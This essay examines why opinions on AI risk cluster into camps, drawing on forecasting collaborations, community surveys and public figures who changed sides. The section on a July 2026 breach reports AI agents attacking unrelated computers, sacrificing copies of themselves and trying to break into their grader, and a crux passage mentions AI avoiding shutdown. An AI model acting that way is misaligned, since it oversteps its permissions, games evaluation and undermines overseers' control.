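In a survey at the end, each side could give the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why the groups stayed apart. The result doesn't rule out conformity, since a person can understand an argument and still reject it because her friends do. But it counts against the idea that people in either group were repeating opinions they had never compared with the alternatives.

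If members had conformed to their own group, their estimates should have moved closer together. The worried participants' estimates ranged from 4% to 65% at the start and from 2.4% to 55% at the end. In terms of odds, the highest estimate went from about 45 times the lowest to about 50 times, so there is no sign that they converged. The sceptics' range narrowed a great deal because their lowest estimate rose from 0.0000001% to 0.0001%. However, a range depends on only two people, and one sceptic had only corrected a typing error. The Forecasting Research Institute has published participants' forecasts on shorter-term questions under aliases in *adversarial-collab*, so other researchers could look for convergence more carefully.

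The participants also searched for cruxes, questions about events before 2030 whose answers would change their estimates most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. After the escapes and attacks of July 2026, it would be interesting to ask the same 22 people for new estimates.

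One crux was whether participants' own peers would change their minds about AI risk, and both groups expected to learn a lot from this. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people might follow their peers to fit in, but think it more likely that they would treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence. Treating it that way is sensible, but it is still a kind of deference.

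Sceptics who barely change their estimates may still be open to persuasion. Suppose an open-minded forecaster puts the risk at 0.1%. She can't consistently believe that there is more than a 10% chance she will later put it at 1% or higher, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already gives an average of 0.1%. She should therefore expect most discussions to leave her estimate below 1%.

The groups differed more in how they reasoned. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps because any step might fail. The worried participants replied that human survival also requires many things to go right. They started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of others. Both sides have a point, and the argument depends on which outcome people should treat as the default once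 machines are much more capable than humans.

Pessimistic arguments on Fridman's podcast were slightly longer than optimistic ones, averaging 5.85 premises compared with 5.47, but the difference is too small to settle which camp is right. If every premise were independent, necessary and 90% likely to be true, the typical pessimistic conclusion would be about 54% likely and the typical optimistic one about 56%.

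The sceptics were not techno-optimists. Their median forecast was a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100, compared with 88% in the worried group. They gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, kill half of humanity or make people very unhappy within the next thousand years, while the worried group gave 40%. The largest difference was over timing. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

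So people with a low p(doom) don't necessarily want to accelerate. Andreessen and these sceptics could give the same estimate and still disagree about whether governments should do anything.

Koçak and colleagues see the project as support for their own finding that people disagree about AI mainly because they differ in their forecasts and their ideas about causes. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) is a version of the project published in a journal two years after the discussions ended. But both studies looked at people who were willing to explain themselves at length, so the findings may not apply well to people who quickly picked a side on Twitter.

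### How much a p(doom) can tell us

Estimates of extinction risk depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. In another survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when the question asked for a percentage. When it asked for odds in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. By comparison, the worried participants' final median in the two-month project was only about 170 times the sceptics'.

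Both groups answered the same question, so wording can't explain that gap. But differences in wording could mislead anyone who compares estimates from different surveys, or compares a safety researcher's p(doom) with a number that an e/acc supporter made up as a joke.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), raises a more basic objection, that our uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance, which a single probability describes badly. Imagine a die with a star on one face, two blank faces, and three faces you haven't seen. If someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, one in six is a reasonable answer, since you know of only one star. If they ask whether a star could come up, you might say four in six, because up to four faces could have one.

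Two people who know the same facts about AI could therefore give very different estimates of its risk. An optimist might count only the dangers that researchers have demonstrated, while a pessimist might count every danger they haven't ruled out. A survey would record a large disagreement about risk, although the two disagree mainly about how to treat what isn't known. CSET suggests reporting two figures, one for belief and one for plausibility, which would make this difference visible.

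### What effective altruists think other effective altruists believe

If people hide their doubts, members of a group should overestimate how much the others agree. In 2024, the technology company AE Studio tested something close to this in the AI safety community. It surveyed about 250 active effective altruists and 125 alignment researchers, recruited mainly through LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. It asked for their own opinions, then for their guesses about what their community as a whole believed.

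The effective altruists surveyed expected one another to rate the promise of work on AI risk at 4.43 out of 5, but the actual average was 3.84. They rated global health and animal welfare higher. Only about a quarter agreed that EA should focus mainly on causes that affect the very long-term future, although respondents predicted that more than 40% would.

Alignment researchers similarly misjudged one another's views on some questions. Most didn't expect AGI within five years but thought their colleagues did. They were also more hopeful than their colleagues assumed about making real progress on alignment before AGI arrives. They guessed well on other questions, such as which areas of alignment research their colleagues found most promising.

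Preference falsification, as Kuran describes it, could produce mistakes like these. A young effective altruist who cares most about malaria may keep quiet at a meeting about AI because she thinks she is the only one. But effective altruists could also have misjudged one another without anyone hiding their views. Large donors spend heavily on AI safety, and people who work on it publish a lot, so a member could easily mistake the most visible opinions for the most common ones.

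The effective altruists' guesses didn't match AE Studio's sample, but they may have described the wider community accurately if the sample was unusual. Researchers at Rethink Priorities, which runs larger surveys of the movement, objected that their own results looked quite different. In their surveys, people who worked for EA organisations or directly on EA causes ranked AI risk and biosecurity above global poverty and animal welfare, while less involved members ranked global poverty higher.

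AE Studio replied that its respondents were also highly involved, since each spent more than five hours a week on an EA cause, and that the two surveys had asked different questions. AE Studio had asked how promising each cause was, so respondents could call every cause promising, while Rethink Priorities had asked which causes deserved resources, which forces people to choose. This could explain part of the difference. Still, Rethink Priorities' surveys were much larger and allowed better comparisons between people at different levels of involvement, so I trust them more about what the movement as a whole believes.

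The pattern Rethink Priorities found fits both sorting and conformity. AE Studio found no clear difference between newer and longer-standing members in how promising they considered work on AI risk. That counts slightly against gradual conformity, but newcomers might adapt within their first few months, and longer-standing members who disagreed may have left.

The survey also found that about 80% of the effective altruists and 55% of the alignment researchers described themselves as progressive to some extent. Only two effective altruists and four alignment researchers called themselves conservative. A community with so few conservatives may overlook objections that conservatives would find obvious, much as investors in a chat full of other investors may overlook the objections of employees.

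Even so, alignment researchers weren't unanimous about policy, though more than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Of the personality traits and moral values AE Studio asked about, how much a researcher valued liberty best predicted her answer. So researchers with much the same evidence about AI may disagree about a pause partly because of their values.

The two-question method would suit e/accs well. A researcher could ask each one how likely an AI takeover is and what the typical e/acc would say. If most gave 5% themselves but expected the typical e/acc to say zero, the movement would look more certain than its members are.

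### Whether there are only two camps

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas object to dividing opinions about AI into two sides, and these studies mostly support them. Two of Field's respondents, for example, would not fit comfortably in either the AI safety community or the techno-optimist one. One thought the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI, when slow harms such as fake news and inequality might build up instead. The other worried about "evil corporations" rather than evil AI.

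People also take different sides on different topics. Koçak and colleagues assigned some podcast conclusions to more than one topic, and about 17% of these were more hopeful on one topic than on another. For instance, the AI researcher Sergey Levine argued that today's systems are dangerous more because they are unreliable than because they are too capable. The models classified this as optimistic about existential risk and pessimistic about everyday safety.

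The superforecasters expected powerful AI and thought a catastrophe unlikely, yet some wanted strong precautions. Many of the academics Field surveyed doubted that current methods would lead to AGI. Andreessen expects powerful AI, dismisses the danger and wants fast development. Calling all of them optimists hides their disagreements, so it would be better to ask separately how powerful AI will become, how likely a catastrophe is, and how fast companies should go.

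The two camps are still useful for studying conformity, because a person can conform only to a group that she knows about and whose approval she might want. E/acc and the AI safety community are such groups, with names, meeting places and admired members, but "people who put the risk below 1%" are not. This is another reason to let people name their own camp. If researchers assigned experts to camps based on their answers, everyone in a camp would appear to agree because of how they were sorted.

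### How the evidence compares

The table sets out the evidence for each pattern, including the personal accounts from e/accs and members of investors' group chats. "Untested" means none of these studies tested the pattern. No pattern counts as shown for either camp, because the samples were too small or too unusual, or the results could be explained another way.

| Pattern | Techno-optimist network | AI safety community |
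|---|---|---|
| People agree with the group before they join | Suggested by a few personal accounts | Suggested by the higher priority that more involved effective altruists give to AI risk, which conformity could also explain |
| Newcomers' opinions move towards the group's | Untested | Untested in the same people over time; AE Studio found no clear difference between newer and older effective altruists |
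| A leader's name changes what members believe | Untested | Untested |
| Members agree more in public than in private | Suggested by accounts of group chats, mostly about politics | Suggested by wrong guesses about colleagues' opinions, which Rethink Priorities' results put in doubt |
| Members change their estimates when trusted peers do | Untested | Suggested by the cruxes that forecasters chose; the sceptics chose a similar one |
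| Members respond to new evidence in the same way as outsiders | Untested | Untested; Field's readings had too little effect to tell |
| Opinions on logically linked questions go together | Suggested among AI experts, but untested among e/accs | Suggested among AI experts, but with too few safety researchers to check separately |

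## People who changed sides

Some well-known people have publicly changed their minds about AI and explained why, and their accounts give some idea of how closely the beliefs in each package are linked. If a person gives up one belief and keeps the rest, the links are fairly weak. Social influence is more likely if she changes her mind about takeover, regulation, jobs and open release all at once, soon after finding new colleagues and friends. But she may also have revised one opinion that the others depend on, so it helps to know which beliefs changed and when.

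### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had expected machines more intelligent than people to be at least 30 to 50 years away, but language models surprised him and he no longer thought so. He had also come to think that digital networks have an advantage over brains, because a thousand copies of a network can each learn something different and then share it by copying numbers, while people have to explain what they know in words.

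Hinton still thought AI would be enormously useful, especially in medicine, and he said Google had acted responsibly. He hadn't signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, because he didn't think a pause was realistic. He had changed his mind on two closely connected questions, how soon AI would surpass people and how dangerous it would be, but he hadn't adopted the pause, the policy that people worried about AI were best known for at the time. He gave up a senior job, but at 75 he had less to lose by leaving than most people would.

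Yoshua Bengio changed his position in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and he did sign the letter. He had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but came to think it might arrive within 5 to 20 years. In essays on his website, he admitted that he had known the arguments about catastrophe for years without taking them seriously, partly because it is painful to think your life's work might do harm. He had long favoured publishing research openly, but began to doubt that companies should release their most powerful models. He remained hopeful about AI in science and medicine.

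Bengio then turned his research to safety, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit whose early donors included Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. This funding came two years after he became worried about AI, so it can't explain why he did, but it might make it harder for him to stop worrying.

Yann LeCun shared computing's 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He had known them for decades and could read the same papers, yet he remained confident that engineers would keep AI under control. His employer, Meta, had a stake in AI, but so did Google, where Hinton was working when he changed his mind about AI's risks.

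### From forecasting AI to speeding it up

The best-documented move in the other direction came in April 2025, when Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett left Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and founded a company called Mechanize. They planned to build simulated workplaces where AI systems could learn office jobs. Their long-term aim was to automate all work, which they said would make people vastly richer. Open Philanthropy had provided much of Epoch's money, so some people in the AI safety community complained that their community had helped to train its opponents.

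The three founders had held some of the relevant beliefs for a while. In September 2023, Barnett published an essay about the dangers of an indefinite AI pause. In the month they launched the company, Besiroglu and Erdil told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI able to do everything people do might still be about 30 years away. Someone who expects change to be that gradual has less reason to fear a sudden takeover. The founders left a group whose donors were more worried than they were, so their departure looks more like sorting than conformity.

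Their work and finances changed the most. They had worked for Epoch, a non-profit, and now owned shares in a start-up whose investors included Patel and Patrick Collison. Later that year they argued in an essay that full automation will come no matter who builds it. This belief suits their business plan, and they may hold it more firmly than they would have at Epoch, just as debaters can persuade themselves of the side they were assigned.

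Zack Korman told Shapira, in *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, that he had read Nick Bostrom at Oxford and was worrying about AI catastrophe as early as 2016. He later moved from law into AI security and now expects humanity to survive. He thinks security failures will do limited damage first, which will give people many chances to learn and, if necessary, to stop the development of superintelligence. He has written that the focus on extinction will get people killed, but he still supports AI safety and much of the policy he favored before. His new profession may have influenced him, because people who work in security see many attacks eventually get contained.

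Prominent e/accs who publicly came to fear AI are much harder to find. The nearest case is Connor Leahy, who went from building open models to campaigning against the race for superhuman AI, but he had already started an AI safety company before e/acc existed. Few e/accs may have changed their minds, or some may have deleted the half-joking "e/acc" tag from their profiles without saying so publicly.

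Many of the people who fear AI most have helped to found labs that develop it. El Espectador's *La paradoja de frenar la IA* notes that Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI because he was worried about DeepMind, Dario Amodei left OpenAI over safety and founded Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher with a large following on X, thinks the pressure to develop AI comes from organisations themselves. Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* quotes him as saying that "no matter what the original goal", organisations converge on speeding up the arrival of advanced AI.

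### The Hugging Face breach

Individual changes of mind are hard to compare because each person had different reasons. But in July 2026, everyone learned within days that AI agents OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that METR's investigators later found the agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed copies of themselves so that the group could succeed, and tried to break into the program that was grading them.

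The breach was more awkward for optimists than for pessimists, because it is difficult to call a system a harmless tool when it does elaborate things nobody asked for. But it didn't refute every reason for calm. Korman expects frequent, survivable failures before anything worse, and that is roughly what happened. The breach also had no obvious bearing on whether jobs will recover or whether regulation favours big companies, so an optimist could reasonably have changed her mind only about the risk of an AI takeover.

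In late July, employees of the leading American laboratories published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing or coordinating the development of the most advanced AI. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for this, a milder request than an immediate slowdown. Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* reports more than 1,300 signatories. Alexander's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* lists among them the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and five of Anthropic's seven co-founders. Amodei's name appeared a little later than the others, perhaps because he didn't want his staff to feel obliged to sign.

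Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, had also worked at OpenAI. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) quotes his accusation that the companies were "gambling with our lives". Around the start of October, Robert O'Callahan left Google, where his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper. O'Callahan says in Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that he enjoyed the work and loved his colleagues but thought AI was already progressing too fast. He gave up an income and daily contact with people he liked, so conformity to those around him is a poor explanation for his decision. However, either man could have had the same fears for years before deciding to act on them, so we can't tell from the resignations when they became worried.

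### What support for pacing meant

A few days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recent months had convinced him companies must improve their models more slowly. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, as companies used it to build its successors, and the breach had shown him what a more capable swarm of agents might do. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that even "an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside every leading company, then agreeing on limits among democratic countries, then seeking an agreement with authoritarian ones.

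Amodei remained hopeful about AI, predicting in the same essay that it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also adopted only part of the cautious side's programme. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes him two months later still calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. He had been worried about AI for at least ten years, so he changed his mind mainly about how fast it was safe to develop it.

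Sam Altman agreed with Amodei that companies needed to pace frontier development, and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that this doesn't commit him to any particular policy. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, also expressed support. Neither Musk nor Hassabis had signed the July letter, so their public positions shifted in about six weeks.

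Altman, Musk and Hassabis changed their strategy but needn't have changed their estimates of the risk, so it would be a mistake to count them as converts to the AI safety camp. Altman and Hassabis had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Musk had signed the pause letter the same year and backed California's safety bill in 2024. Someone who has always put the chance of catastrophe at 10% may oppose a slowdown while he thinks his rivals will ignore it, then support one when they seem willing to join.

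People can support pacing and still want AI as soon as possible. The technology writer Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, summarizes his position as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". An accelerationist could reason that one terrible accident would bring decades of restrictions, as happened to nuclear power in some countries, and that a few careful years now would get everyone to abundance sooner. She could come to support pacing for this reason without thinking extinction any more likely than she did before.

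People on the cautious side can also change which policies they support, as Dan Hendrycks did. At a New York conference in November, he called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, with an exemption for specialised models such as those that predict protein shapes. According to *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), he said he used to prefer narrow technical rules, but companies had blocked them for years. He also thought the midterm elections had given politicians more room to act. Neither reason requires him to think AI is more dangerous than he did before. The moderator said Hendrycks had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until hours earlier, so he seems to have left those roles at about the time he became more outspoken.

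### Optimists who moved and optimists who didn't

The economics writer Noah Smith is probably the clearest example of someone who separated two beliefs that many techno-optimists hold together. In 2023 he argued that language models weren't going to destroy the human race. In 2026, introducing Fist and Khan's essay on his blog, he wrote that he loves AI but sees a substantial chance that it will kill most people within a decade or two by designing viruses. He didn't then accept everything else his new allies believed. By November, after hearing many arguments in San Francisco about AI that rapidly improves itself, he had grown sceptical that this was the right thing to argue about, as he explains in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*

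Marc Andreessen had raised his estimate of what AI can do before the breach. On Joe Rogan's podcast in the first half of 2026, he said that the latest models were "as smart as a person" and that artificial general intelligence had therefore arrived, according to TechRadar's *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago’* (2026). He still dismissed fears about jobs, as he had in 2023. He compared AI to electricity and computers, and thought workers were more likely to become addicted to producing more and sleep less.

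That may be consistent, since he always expected AI to be powerful. But his old reassurance about jobs becomes less convincing as AI improves. Guillaume Verdon debated Vitalik Buterin about steering AI in April, before the breach, so the debate, like Andreessen's interview, can't show how Verdon reacted to it.

Meta's chief scientist signed the July letter, but Mark Zuckerberg didn't, and Meta's official account didn't endorse it. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, became one of the industry's most prominent opponents of a slowdown. Both men had obvious commercial reasons to continue, but people may also have principled reasons. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, said on a panel with Hendrycks that today's models already count as AGI. He objected to a ban on training because enforcing it would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". His objection concerns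 government power and would apply whether the chance of catastrophe were 1% or 20%.

The psychologist Steven Pinker remained calm without belonging to e/acc or running an AI company. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, by Alexander, summarizes Pinker's argument that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can increase without limit. In Pinker's view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observing it and experimenting. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that Pinker has doubted further progress since 2019. It's fair to hold that record against Pinker. But a break-in by AI agents doesn't settle whether intelligence has natural limits, so his refusal to change his mind isn't good evidence of stubbornness or social pressure.

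### Whether pacing was good for business

Many people suspected that Amodei's essay was really about money. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race at the time, had just reported two profitable quarters in a row, and was preparing to go public. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in asking everyone to slow down. Karpf is willing to accept that Amodei is sincere, and mainly objects to letting AI companies police themselves.

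Some details of Amodei's proposal would protect Anthropic as well as America. He wants the country to restrict China's access to chips and to stop rivals from copying leading models by training on their answers. David Sacks again warned that regulation could shut out new companies. Donald Trump took the opposite view and asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express replied by citing the economist George Stigler's theory that industries often obtain regulation because it benefits them.

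Amodei kept calling for pacing after Anthropic had sold shares. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dates the sale to 19 November. Eleven days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes legislation and describes further steps that Anthropic would take voluntarily. This counts against the simplest version of the suspicion, that the call for pacing was only a way to sell shares. However, he would have looked ridiculous if he had dropped the subject so soon, and Anthropic still had a lead to protect.

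Anthropic gave up fairly little with its voluntary steps, however. It agreed to try waiting 14 days before using a new model for AI research. Lifland, who works for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a pause, estimates that keeping this rule throughout the coming period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The company also delayed a large training run by six weeks, which he estimates, using his model, would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. He thinks the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the automation of research by about two months.

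A small concession reveals little about what a person believes. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone might still offer a delay of only two weeks, because a rival could overtake him during a longer one. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, explains that a company which holds back may lose customers, investors and researchers. She works for 80,000 Hours and wants government action, but the companies' behaviour fits her account. El Espectador notes that two days after agreeing with Amodei, Musk announced plans for four more versions of his chatbot Grok, and that Altman was promising a big launch that same week. Both men may have wanted AI development to slow down but been unwilling to go first.

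Mowshowitz has a different answer to the charge that warnings are marketing. He argues that if companies wanted the public to fear extinction, they wouldn't discourage their employees from discussing it, and worried employees wouldn't keep resigning to talk about it. This is convincing about the employees but less so about chief executives, who might like a warning they can word themselves and dislike one from somebody who has just quit.

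Another theory is that OpenAI and Anthropic secretly arranged the July letter and let safety groups front it, so that it would look spontaneous and cause fewer problems with competition law. Alexander, who welcomed the letter, put the chance of this at about 30%. Even if the theory were true, the signatories could still have been sincere, since people can agree with a letter regardless of who organised it.

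### Why public converts are a poor sample

Worry was already common among AI researchers, so the letter's more than a thousand signatures in a few days may not reflect mass conversion. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* cites a large survey, led by Katja Grace, in which the median researcher put the chance of extinction or something as bad at 5% to 10%. Alexander thinks the letter's main effect inside the companies was to let everyone know their bosses approved of a slowdown. Mowshowitz calls what followed a preference cascade, the kind of sudden collapse Timur Kuran describes. If he is right, the summer changed what many people were willing to say more than it changed their views.

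Approval from senior figures could also have led some people to sign out of conformity. An engineer who had never worried about AI might have signed because her chief scientist did, just as a founder might add an e/acc tag because Andreessen has one. The signatures alone don't show who was conforming and who had been privately frightened for years.

The public also hears about an odd selection of converts. Noahpinion lists several people who left AI companies with similar warnings before Coxon, including Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Mrinank Sharma, and none drew nearly as much attention. Smith isn't sure why Coxon did. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the journalist Jasmine Sun suggests it was because the public was already angry about data centres and the companies that build them. By then musicians were sharing Coxon's post, and Kokotajlo had been a guest on Joe Rogan's podcast.

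Suppose 1,000 people in the industry became more worried that autumn and another 1,000 became calmer. If 5% of the worried group and 1% of the calmer group announced it, the public would see 50 converts to concern and 10 to optimism. Resigning in alarm makes a good story, while an engineer who gradually stops worrying usually keeps working.

Changing sides can have consequences besides attention. Coxon later pledged to donate his equity, and critics accused people like him of taking part in a paid campaign. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders promoted many of these attacks, though he accepts that well-funded groups were also spreading warnings about AI. People who move toward accelerationism can lose old friends and gain investors. The people who most need their camp's approval may therefore be the least likely to announce that they have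 left.

Even honest converts may describe their old opinions inaccurately. People often remember their past beliefs as closer to their current ones, which would make a real change look smaller. Someone who tells the story to large audiences may exaggerate her former confidence, because the contrast makes her more persuasive. Hinton's and Bengio's earlier views are easier to check than most, since both talked publicly about AI for years before they became alarmed.
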